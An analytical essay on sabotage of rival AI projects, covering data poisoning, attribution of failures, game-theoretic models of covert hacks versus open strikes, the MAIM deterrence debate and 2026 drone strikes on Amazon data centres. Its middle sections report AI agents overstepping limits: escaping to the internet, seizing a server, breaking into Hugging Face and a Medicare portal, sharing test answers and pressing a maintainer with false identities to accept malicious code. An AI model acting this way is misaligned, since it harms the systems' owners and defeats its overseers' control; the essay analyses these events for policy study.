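A defective chip can also produce wrong answers while appearing to work normally, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed it for six interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. In the newer Meta job, similar numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, the error affected 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters, the numbers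 adjusted during training.

Meta now looks for unreliable servers by running the same calculation several times and comparing the results. This method can't detect corrupted training data, because healthy servers process the same bad data the same way every time.

Corrupted data is hard to notice because nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be. If the model turns out worse than its developers hoped, they may conclude that their idea was wrong. Heather Ames became suspicious of her failed experiments when the same experiments worked in another laboratory. An AI developer can repeat a small experiment on other machines, but repeating a full training run would mean paying for it twice.

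Lawyers have discussed data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as a weapon against rival states. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, quote a US commission's warning that even small changes to the data can have serious consequences. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, recommends that the United States use data poisoning covertly. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he claims that poisoning by an insider is hard to detect and "nearly impossible to attribute".

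Conti gives no example of a successful operation, so this is an advocate's expectation, not a finding. He lists defences, such as checking where data comes from and monitoring models for unusual behaviour. He warns that if a poisoned military system killed civilians, its owner might try to blame the United States. A government whose system failed for ordinary reasons could be tempted to do the same.

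### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose that 1 failure in 200 is sabotage, and a developer has a test that flags 80% of sabotage and 5% of ordinary faults. Out of 1,000 failures, 5 are sabotage and 995 are ordinary. The test flags 4 of the 5 and about 50 of the 995. The probability that a flagged failure is sabotage is therefore:

(0.005 × 0.8) / (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.074

About 93% of the alarms are false, even though the test correctly classifies most acts of sabotage and most ordinary failures. If the developer blamed a rival for every alarm, it would make about 12 false accusations for each correct one. It would still miss one act of sabotage in five and have no reason to look for it, since only about 1 in 950 unflagged failures is sabotage.

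The result depends heavily on how common sabotage is, which nobody knows:

| Share of failures that are sabotage | Chance that a flagged failure is sabotage | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 12 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.8% | 125 |

Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One that believes it is in a ruthless race will assume that sabotage is common, and will blame an attack for a failure that a more relaxed developer would attribute to a faulty chip.

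If 1 in 200 failures were sabotage, Llama 3 would have had about two acts of sabotage in 54 days. A cluster with 80 failures a day would have one every two and a half days, which seems far too many. Ordinary failures increase with the number of machines, but there is no reason for the number of saboteurs to increase at the same rate. Sabotage therefore probably makes up a smaller share of failures in the largest projects, which makes each alarm less reliable.

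A developer can improve on this by running a second test on every flagged failure. If the two tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a failure that both flag is sabotage 56% of the time. This rises to 95% for a failure flagged by three such tests. But requiring three positive results would miss 49% of all sabotage, compared with 20% for a single test. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because an ordinary fault strange enough to cause a false positive on one test may well cause one on the next.

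Knowing what kind of failure sabotage would cause also helps. If 1 in 200 of the 678 interruptions Meta listed were sabotage, that would be about 3. If all 3 were among the 37 numerical errors, about 59% of the numerical errors flagged by the original test would be sabotage, and all its alarms in other categories would be false. This is only an illustration, because Meta traced the actual numerical errors to seven servers. A developer that guessed the wrong category would miss the sabotage altogether.

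A reliable test for sabotage does not identify the saboteur. Suppose three tests make the developer 95% sure of sabotage and, if it was sabotage, the evidence gives a 60% chance that rival A was responsible. The developer should then be only 57% sure that A attacked it. In Baliga and colleagues' example, Iran needed to be more than 75% sure before it retaliated.

But a developer doesn't need much certainty to take precautions. If undetected sabotage would cost 100 and a thorough check costing 2 would prevent that loss, a 7% chance of sabotage justifies the check, because it would save about 7 on average. Retaliating at the same probability would punish a rival for an accident about 93% of the time. An innocent employee who was accused would suffer as Ames did, even though accusing an employee may seem less risky than accusing a rival.

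### Two intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions on its own. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Neither intrusion was sabotage of a rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and the other agent was assigned to research medical spending. OpenAI says both intrusions were unintended. They are still useful evidence of how long it can take a victim to notice an intruder and find out who sent it.

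The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion that week, partly with AI. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was involved and named no culprit.

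OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role through this exchange.

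It took nine days from the start of the intrusion to identify OpenAI as the source. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to compare findings, which a saboteur would be very unlikely to do. Without that contact, Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI from the server name, but it would probably have taken longer, and a more careful attacker might not have left that clue.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings about its agents. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal server, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the server only when their activity overloaded it on 4 July, causing an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents were back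 on the internet the next day. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company has admitted it could have reacted sooner.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the earlier warnings and the discovery on 20 July.

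The Medicare intrusion took much longer to come to light. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released on 23 November, the agent broke into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address for tips from the public.

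The agency's security team first saw the email the next day and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 54 days into the 83-day period, and it told the victim 29 days after that. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If the intruder had belonged to someone who wanted to hide the break-in, Australia might still not know about it.

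The delay was shorter once OpenAI began monitoring its agents in real time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to a later break-in within 48 hours. But whoever runs the intruding agents does this monitoring, and a government that ordered an attack would have no reason to share the results.

In May, OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. Outside researchers uncovered both incidents before OpenAI disclosed them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

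### Claiming that it was an accident

OpenAI has acknowledged these intrusions but says it never intended them. Someone who had ordered an attack could say the same. The deniability discussed so far depends on hiding or denying responsibility, but a saboteur who blames a malfunctioning agent admits responsibility for the agent and denies only the intention. The victim can therefore detect the attack and attribute it but still be unsure whether to punish it.

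In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, asked whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" settles liability. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently for now. Lawyers cited in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* said that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, and that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks in by itself.

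Investigators may also give such cases less attention. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested the bureau should concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that separates "control incidents", in which an agent exceeds its limits without instructions, from actions that an adversary directs. Telling the two apart may require the agent's instructions and records, which its owner controls.

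Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea that an agent acted on its own. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), he says this description deflects some of the blame from OpenAI, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards.

These commentators are discussing companies, but a government could use the same excuse. Genuine accidents would make it more believable, and OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Even signs of concealment no longer prove that a person meant harm. In a British government test, an agent used false identities, without being instructed to, to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

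An agent that steals test answers is plausibly trying to pass a test, but that excuse would be harder to make for one that goes straight to a competitor's training data and corrupts it. Repetition also weakens the excuse. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times article, that proving such incidents foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard" now that they have begun to happen. A developer that could foresee the danger and did nothing may be negligent even if it did not order the act.

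Victims could ignore intention, as Israel did when it held Hamas responsible for rockets that other groups fired from Gaza. Some legal scholars propose a similar rule for AI companies, called strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its agents do even if it took every precaution. A company could then no longer avoid paying damages by claiming the harm was an accident. But a company that found a real accident in its records would also have a reason to keep quiet about it, and Australia might never have learned about the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email.

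## Covert cyber disruption or an open strike on an AI project

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI project can hack it secretly or bomb it openly. The hack costs less and is less likely to start a war, but it probably gains less time. Nobody has measured how much time either attack would gain or how the victim would respond, so the figures in the comparison below are invented for illustration.

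### What a month of delay is worth

Let B be the value to the attacker of each month by which it delays the rival. All costs are in the same units as B. The attacker's expected payoff is:

payoff = B × expected months gained − operating cost − punishment probability × retaliation cost

Suppose a covert cyber operation has a 40% chance of delaying the project by five months, so it gains two months on average. It costs 2 to carry out and has a 30% chance of bringing retaliation that costs the attacker 40. An open strike has a 90% chance of causing a delay of a year, which makes 10.8 months on average. It costs 10, and retaliation worth 150 is certain. The payoffs are:

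Covert operation: 2B − 2 − 0.3 × 40 = 2B − 14

Open strike: 10.8B − 10 − 1 × 150 = 10.8B − 160

The covert operation is better for the attacker than doing nothing once B is above 7. The strike is better than doing nothing once B is above about 14.8, but the covert operation remains the better option until B reaches about 16.6.

| B | Covert operation | Open strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
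| 5 | −4 | −106 | No attack |
| 10 | 6 | −52 | Covert operation |
| 16 | 18 | 12.8 | Covert operation |
| 20 | 26 | 56 | Open strike |

B would probably rise as the rival came closer to finishing, so a government that began with hacking could come to prefer an open strike. Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations suit long rivalries with low stakes, which supports the same conclusion.

The formula treats every month as equally valuable, which is doubtful in a race. An attacker one month behind needs only a short delay to take the lead, so the other ten months of delay from a strike may add little. An attacker six months behind might gain nothing from a hack that delays its rival by five months.

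### When the victim can always identify the attacker

Suppose that the victim notices every covert attack and always retaliates when it knows the culprit. The 30% is then the chance that it correctly identifies the attacker. If investigators could always do so, the covert operation's payoff would fall to 2B − 42. That is positive only when B is above 21, and at those values the strike is far better.

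| B | Victim identifies 30% of culprits | Victim identifies all culprits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | No attack | No attack |
| 7 to 14.8 | Covert operation | No attack |
| 14.8 to 16.6 | Covert operation | Open strike |
| Above 16.6 | Open strike | Open strike |

Perfect attribution stops attacks by governments that place a moderate value on delay. But a government with a B of 16 switches to bombing, because its payoff from hacking has dropped from 18 to −10 while its payoff from a strike is still 12.8. The victim then loses 10.8 months instead of two and may also have to fight a war.

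To compare the two effects, suppose B is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20. With the weaker attribution, the government attacks in 65% of cases, mostly covertly. With perfect attribution, it attacks in 26% of cases, always openly. The victim's average delay is 2.8 months either way, because each added strike delays the victim more than five times as long as the hack it replaces. The two averages are equal whatever the costs, as long as all values of B are equally likely and the strike is the best choice at the top of the range. Better attribution shortens the average delay if low values of B are more common, and lengthens it if many governments have a B of about 15 or 16.

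Baliga and colleagues found that better information can backfire when it makes the defender less sure which of several suspects to punish. Here there is only one suspect and the evidence is perfect, but better information can still backfire because the attacker also has the option of an open strike.

Attribution is also only one of three steps to punishment. The same 30% could come from a 75% chance of detection, a 50% chance of attribution and an 80% chance that the victim is willing to respond. Perfect attribution would then raise the probability of punishment only to 60%. The covert operation would be worthwhile above 13 and remain the better choice up to about 15.2, so fewer governments would switch to bombing.

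Better computer security can cause the same switch. If it halved the covert operation's expected gain to one month, hacking would be worthwhile only above 14, and the strike would become the better option at about 14.9.

### Which figures matter most

Changing one figure at a time shows what each of them affects:

| Change | Covert operation pays above | Strike is better above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 16.6 |
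| Covert punishment probability doubles to 0.6 | 13 | 15.2 |
| Covert operation gains 4 months instead of 2 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Strike gains 5.4 months instead of 10.8 | 7 | 42.9 |
| Retaliation for a strike costs 75 instead of 150 | 7 | 8.1 |
| Retaliation for a strike costs 300 instead of 150 | 7 | 33.6 |

The chance of punishment strongly affects whether hacking is worthwhile, but it hardly changes the point at which a government would rather bomb than hack. That point depends mainly on how long the strike's damage lasts and how violently the victim responds.

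We can separate the value of secrecy from the value of the weapon by adding an admitted cyberattack and an unclaimed explosion to the comparison. In the table, we assume that the explosion carries the same 30% chance of punishment as the secret hack.

| Attack | Expected delay in months | Expected penalty | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Admitted cyberattack | 2 | 40 | 21 |
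| Unclaimed explosion | 10.8 | 45 | 5.1 |
| Open strike | 10.8 | 150 | 14.8 |

Secrecy reduces a hacker's expected penalties by 28 and a bomber's by 105, because the bomber has more retaliation to avoid. On these figures, the unclaimed explosion is the best option whenever any attack is worthwhile, which suggests that a 30% chance of punishment is too low for it. A missile leaves a trail on radar, and a team carrying explosives has to travel, rent equipment and get close to the target, as the Nord Stream investigators found. If the chance of punishment were 90%, the explosion would be worthwhile only above 13.4.

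### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments will sabotage rival AI projects that threaten them, and that this prospect could discourage such projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

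Sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a dangerous AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a state with retaliation after it attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder that begins with covert sabotage, which the ordinary noise of AI training could help to hide. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

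In the illustration, that is true as long as B is below 16.6. But Hendrycks and colleagues also believe the loser of this race could lose its independence, which implies a very high B. If they are right about the stakes, the case for striking openly is stronger than their ladder suggests, unless covert sabotage can gain far more than two months or the victim's retaliation for a strike would be much worse than 150.

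An escalation ladder has the advantage of letting the government hack first and bomb only if the hack fails. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that this gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether harsher measures are necessary. With a B of 20, hacking first and striking only if that fails has a payoff of about 60, compared with 56 for striking at once. With a B of 25, striking at once is better, at 110 to 102. These figures assume that a failed hack wastes no time and doesn't warn the victim to protect itself.

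### Whether the threat needs an author

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI lacks most of them. One condition is that a country under nuclear attack knows whom to retaliate against. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or attack as a swarm of agents with no clear operator, so the victim would not know whom to punish.

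Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A government deciding whether to start a dangerous project has to consider that it might lose the project, and the loss is the same whoever causes it. This seems right for the project's owner, since the delay is just as long if the saboteur is never identified.

Attribution matters more for the saboteur's decision. When the victim identifies only 30% of culprits, sabotage is worthwhile for any government with a B above 7, and slowing many projects that threaten nobody's survival might be worth that much. Poor attribution therefore makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes sabotage harder to confine to the dangerous projects that MAIM is meant to prevent.

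Wildeford and Delaney's objections partly conflict. They also argue that a victim could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, and point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But that threat deters only if the victim has a fair chance of identifying the attacker. Even a small chance can matter, though, when the retaliation is extreme. If a covert operation carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear retaliation, and that retaliation meant a loss of 10,000 for the attacker, the expected penalty would rise by 10 and the operation would be worthwhile only if B exceeded 12.

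In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to show the rival that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow, which conflicts with keeping the sabotage hidden. If the rival mistakes the damage for a faulty chip, it gets no warning, and an anonymous warning is hard to act on. With only two leading powers, the victim might guess who sent it, but an attacker that relies on that guess gives up much of its deniability.

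Wildeford and Delaney add that most people today regard training AI as a normal activity and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand the danger, and they think an attempt to dominate others through superintelligence could be an act of war. If such norms spread, they would probably soften the response to open strikes too. In the illustration, halving the harm from retaliation for a strike lowers the point at which a government prefers bombing from 16.6 to 8.1. A norm meant to make sabotage acceptable could therefore make open strikes more common.

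### Knowing when to attack

A government also needs to know how close its rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold (AI Frontiers, 2025), describes four difficulties in finding out. Chips and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms, but an algorithm may matter more. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing than comparable American models. Progress can also come in bursts too short for spies to follow, and it can happen in many laboratories at once. Finally, spying is provocative because agents who watch a rival's work can also steal it.

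These difficulties could lead a government to attack a harmless project or fail to act against a dangerous one. A modest change in an intelligence estimate can also decide whether it should act covertly or openly. Suppose each month of delay is worth 60 to the government if the rival is close to superintelligence and 2 if it isn't. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is close, its expected B is 13.6 and it should choose a covert operation. At 30%, its expected B is 19.4 and it should bomb the project, although it still thinks the project is probably harmless.

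Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. Their preferred trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. They argue that most forecasts expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also think a threat can work without defining exactly what would trigger a response, as US threats to respond to attacks on the US power grid appear to have done.

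MIRI doubts that this trigger leaves enough time, and also sees a problem with the plan for better monitoring. Superintelligence Strategy proposes threatening sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But the threat has little force until the government can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it would need the inspections to find out. MIRI suggests that governments might have to threaten something other than the AI project to obtain the first inspections, which would be closer to blackmail and more dangerous.

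Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see. They answer MIRI's circularity objection by saying that spying provides enough information at first and agreed inspections can follow. Whether spying provides enough depends on how well the laboratories keep their secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most of them as remarkably lax, but Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder for the United States to penetrate than American ones are for China. If Arnold is right, the United States would be more likely to attack by mistake.

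### Whether the damage would last

Sabotage has to do lasting damage if losing the project is the main thing a rival has to fear. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Even if they notice late, they lose only the work done since that copy. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to other sites, and could later spread training over many places or put it underground.

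MIRI also reports that in two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. MIRI had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage or even physical strikes halted AI development, but it acknowledges that the sample is small.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China to build AI that matches human abilities. In the simplest version, a one-time prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play differs from other models, in which the prospect of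 retaliation can discourage sabotage. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, and so does a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so a threatened state might as well carry on.

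Suppose a state's programme would be worth 100 if it succeeded, finishing it would cost 10 more, and sabotage would ruin it 80% of the time. Continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 and giving up is worth nothing, so the state should stop only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time or the attacker threatens to harm something besides the programme. If sabotage only delays success, the threat is even weaker. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that threats against other targets would be much more likely to escalate.

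Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack, or divert money from research to defences. In the example, defences that cost another 15 would make the state give up once sabotage worked more than 75% of the time, but good defences would also make sabotage work less often. They also argue that a rival that ignores every warning would reveal its hostile intentions, and so justify stronger action. With this reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend the ladder as a whole but give up the claim that its covert steps would be enough against a determined rival.

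Other RAND researchers would rather make the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand rivals' AI weapons without trying to slow AI down. In the formula, a country that could survive its rival's success would have a lower B, and so less reason to choose either kind of attack.

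### Destroying a country's computing capacity

The effect of an open strike depends heavily on how quickly the victim can replace its chips. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the strike causes less delay the further the project is from completion. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90% of it without disrupting the supply of new chips. The strike delays the project by about 6.4 months if the project needs twice the country's original capacity to finish, 3.5 months if it needs four times as much, and less than two months if it needs eight times as much.

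Attacking chip factories as well would add twelve months to each of those delays, if the attack stopped all new chips for a year and deliveries then resumed where they had left off.

A more detailed simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing capacity produces a similar pattern. It sets a target for the computing needed to build superintelligence, projects each country's capacity and compares when the country would reach that target with and without an attack. It also accounts for software improvements, since an algorithm that needs half as many calculations lets the same chips do twice as much work.

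| Attack | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing capacity | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the country already has most of the chips it needs |
| Do both | A similar peak delay, but the attack remains effective for longer |
| Do both and keep destroying 90% of new capacity every month | The longest delay |

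In the simulation, extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack during the last year before superintelligence gains no more than three years in any version. An earlier attack causes a longer delay, but a government would have less evidence that the project was dangerous enough to justify it.

In the simulation, the victim can also give 90% of its surviving computing capacity to its leading AI company, which uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After a smaller attack, the leading company can end up with more computing capacity than it would have had in peacetime.

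These results depend on the victim continuing to build at the planned rate. Investors might refuse to pay for data centres that could be bombed, in which case the delay would be longer unless the government stepped in. The simulation also covers only the loss of computing, not attacks on power stations or researchers. Its forecast of software progress is especially uncertain because it depends on how much AI will speed up AI research.

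Gaining several years would require attacks on several dozen sites, and each site might take several hits to destroy. China would have more targets to hit than the United States and less ability to strike far from home. It also relies on many of the same foreign chip factories as the United States, so destroying them would hurt its own projects.

The illustration therefore probably makes an open strike look too good. It combines a gain of 10.8 months with retaliation less than four times as harmful as retaliation for a hack. A strike that drew such a limited response might gain only a few weeks. Gaining a year could mean bombing dozens of targets in a country with nuclear weapons.

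### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026 give some evidence of how long physical damage lasts. They began on 1 March, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused more damage.

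Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate "availability zones", so that the others can take over if one fails. But Tom's Hardware reported that the first attacks disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes interruptions to banking and payments. AP nevertheless judged the disruption local and limited compared with the worldwide failures that software faults at Amazon had previously caused.

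The damage lasted for months. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirates zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

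Most customers lost much less time than the data centres took to repair. Amazon had advised them to move after the first attacks, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region failed. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that others restored their work elsewhere from backups. An AI developer with saved copies of its model and spare chips in another country could probably do the same. This would be harder for a developer that had lost its only large cluster, because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which it might not be able to rent at short notice. The time needed to repair a data centre is therefore a fair estimate of the delay for projects that can't move, and an upper limit for those that can.

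Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its buildings in the Emirates, and confirmed the next day that they were drones, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. Attributing them to Iran took very little time because Iran was firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states at the time.

Iran later used such an attack to send an open message. On 21 July, the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* quotes them calling this a response to American air strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Nobody had independently verified the claim at the time, and Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so another hit could have done little further harm to its customers.

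### Why a war is a poor guide to peacetime

Any punishment for the attacks on the data centres is hard to identify, because the United States was already bombing Iran before the first one and might have bombed the same targets even if the data centres had never been hit. The July claim came on the same day that the US military reported its tenth consecutive night of strikes, which it said were meant to protect shipping, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran Targets Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*.

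For a government deciding whether to attack, only the retaliation that the attack would add matters. In peacetime, an open strike might start a war, so the illustration gives it a penalty of 150. Once a war has begun, bombing one more building may add very little retaliation. If the added penalty were 10, the open strike would be worthwhile whenever B was above about 1.9, and a government would have no reason to prefer the covert operation. Iran's willingness to attack openly in March therefore doesn't show that it, or anyone else, would do so during a peaceful race.

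Iran's aims also differed, since it was retaliating against the United States and the countries that hosted American bases rather than trying to catch up with a rival AI project. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its work. There is also no public measure of how much the attacks delayed the development of a new model. The sites were in small countries within easy reach of Iranian drones, whereas most of the computing in a race between the United States and China would be in a nuclear-armed country.

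The attacks show how potential victims adapt. Reuters reports that the Emirates is revising its plans for a large AI data centre and may spread it over several sites or build parts of it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that such centres are too large and give off too much heat for this to be easy, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* predicts that this will add to an already high cost. If these measures work, an open strike would gain the attacker less time. But an underground data centre would still need imported chips, imported software and staff, so it would be no better protected against a hacker or a disloyal employee.
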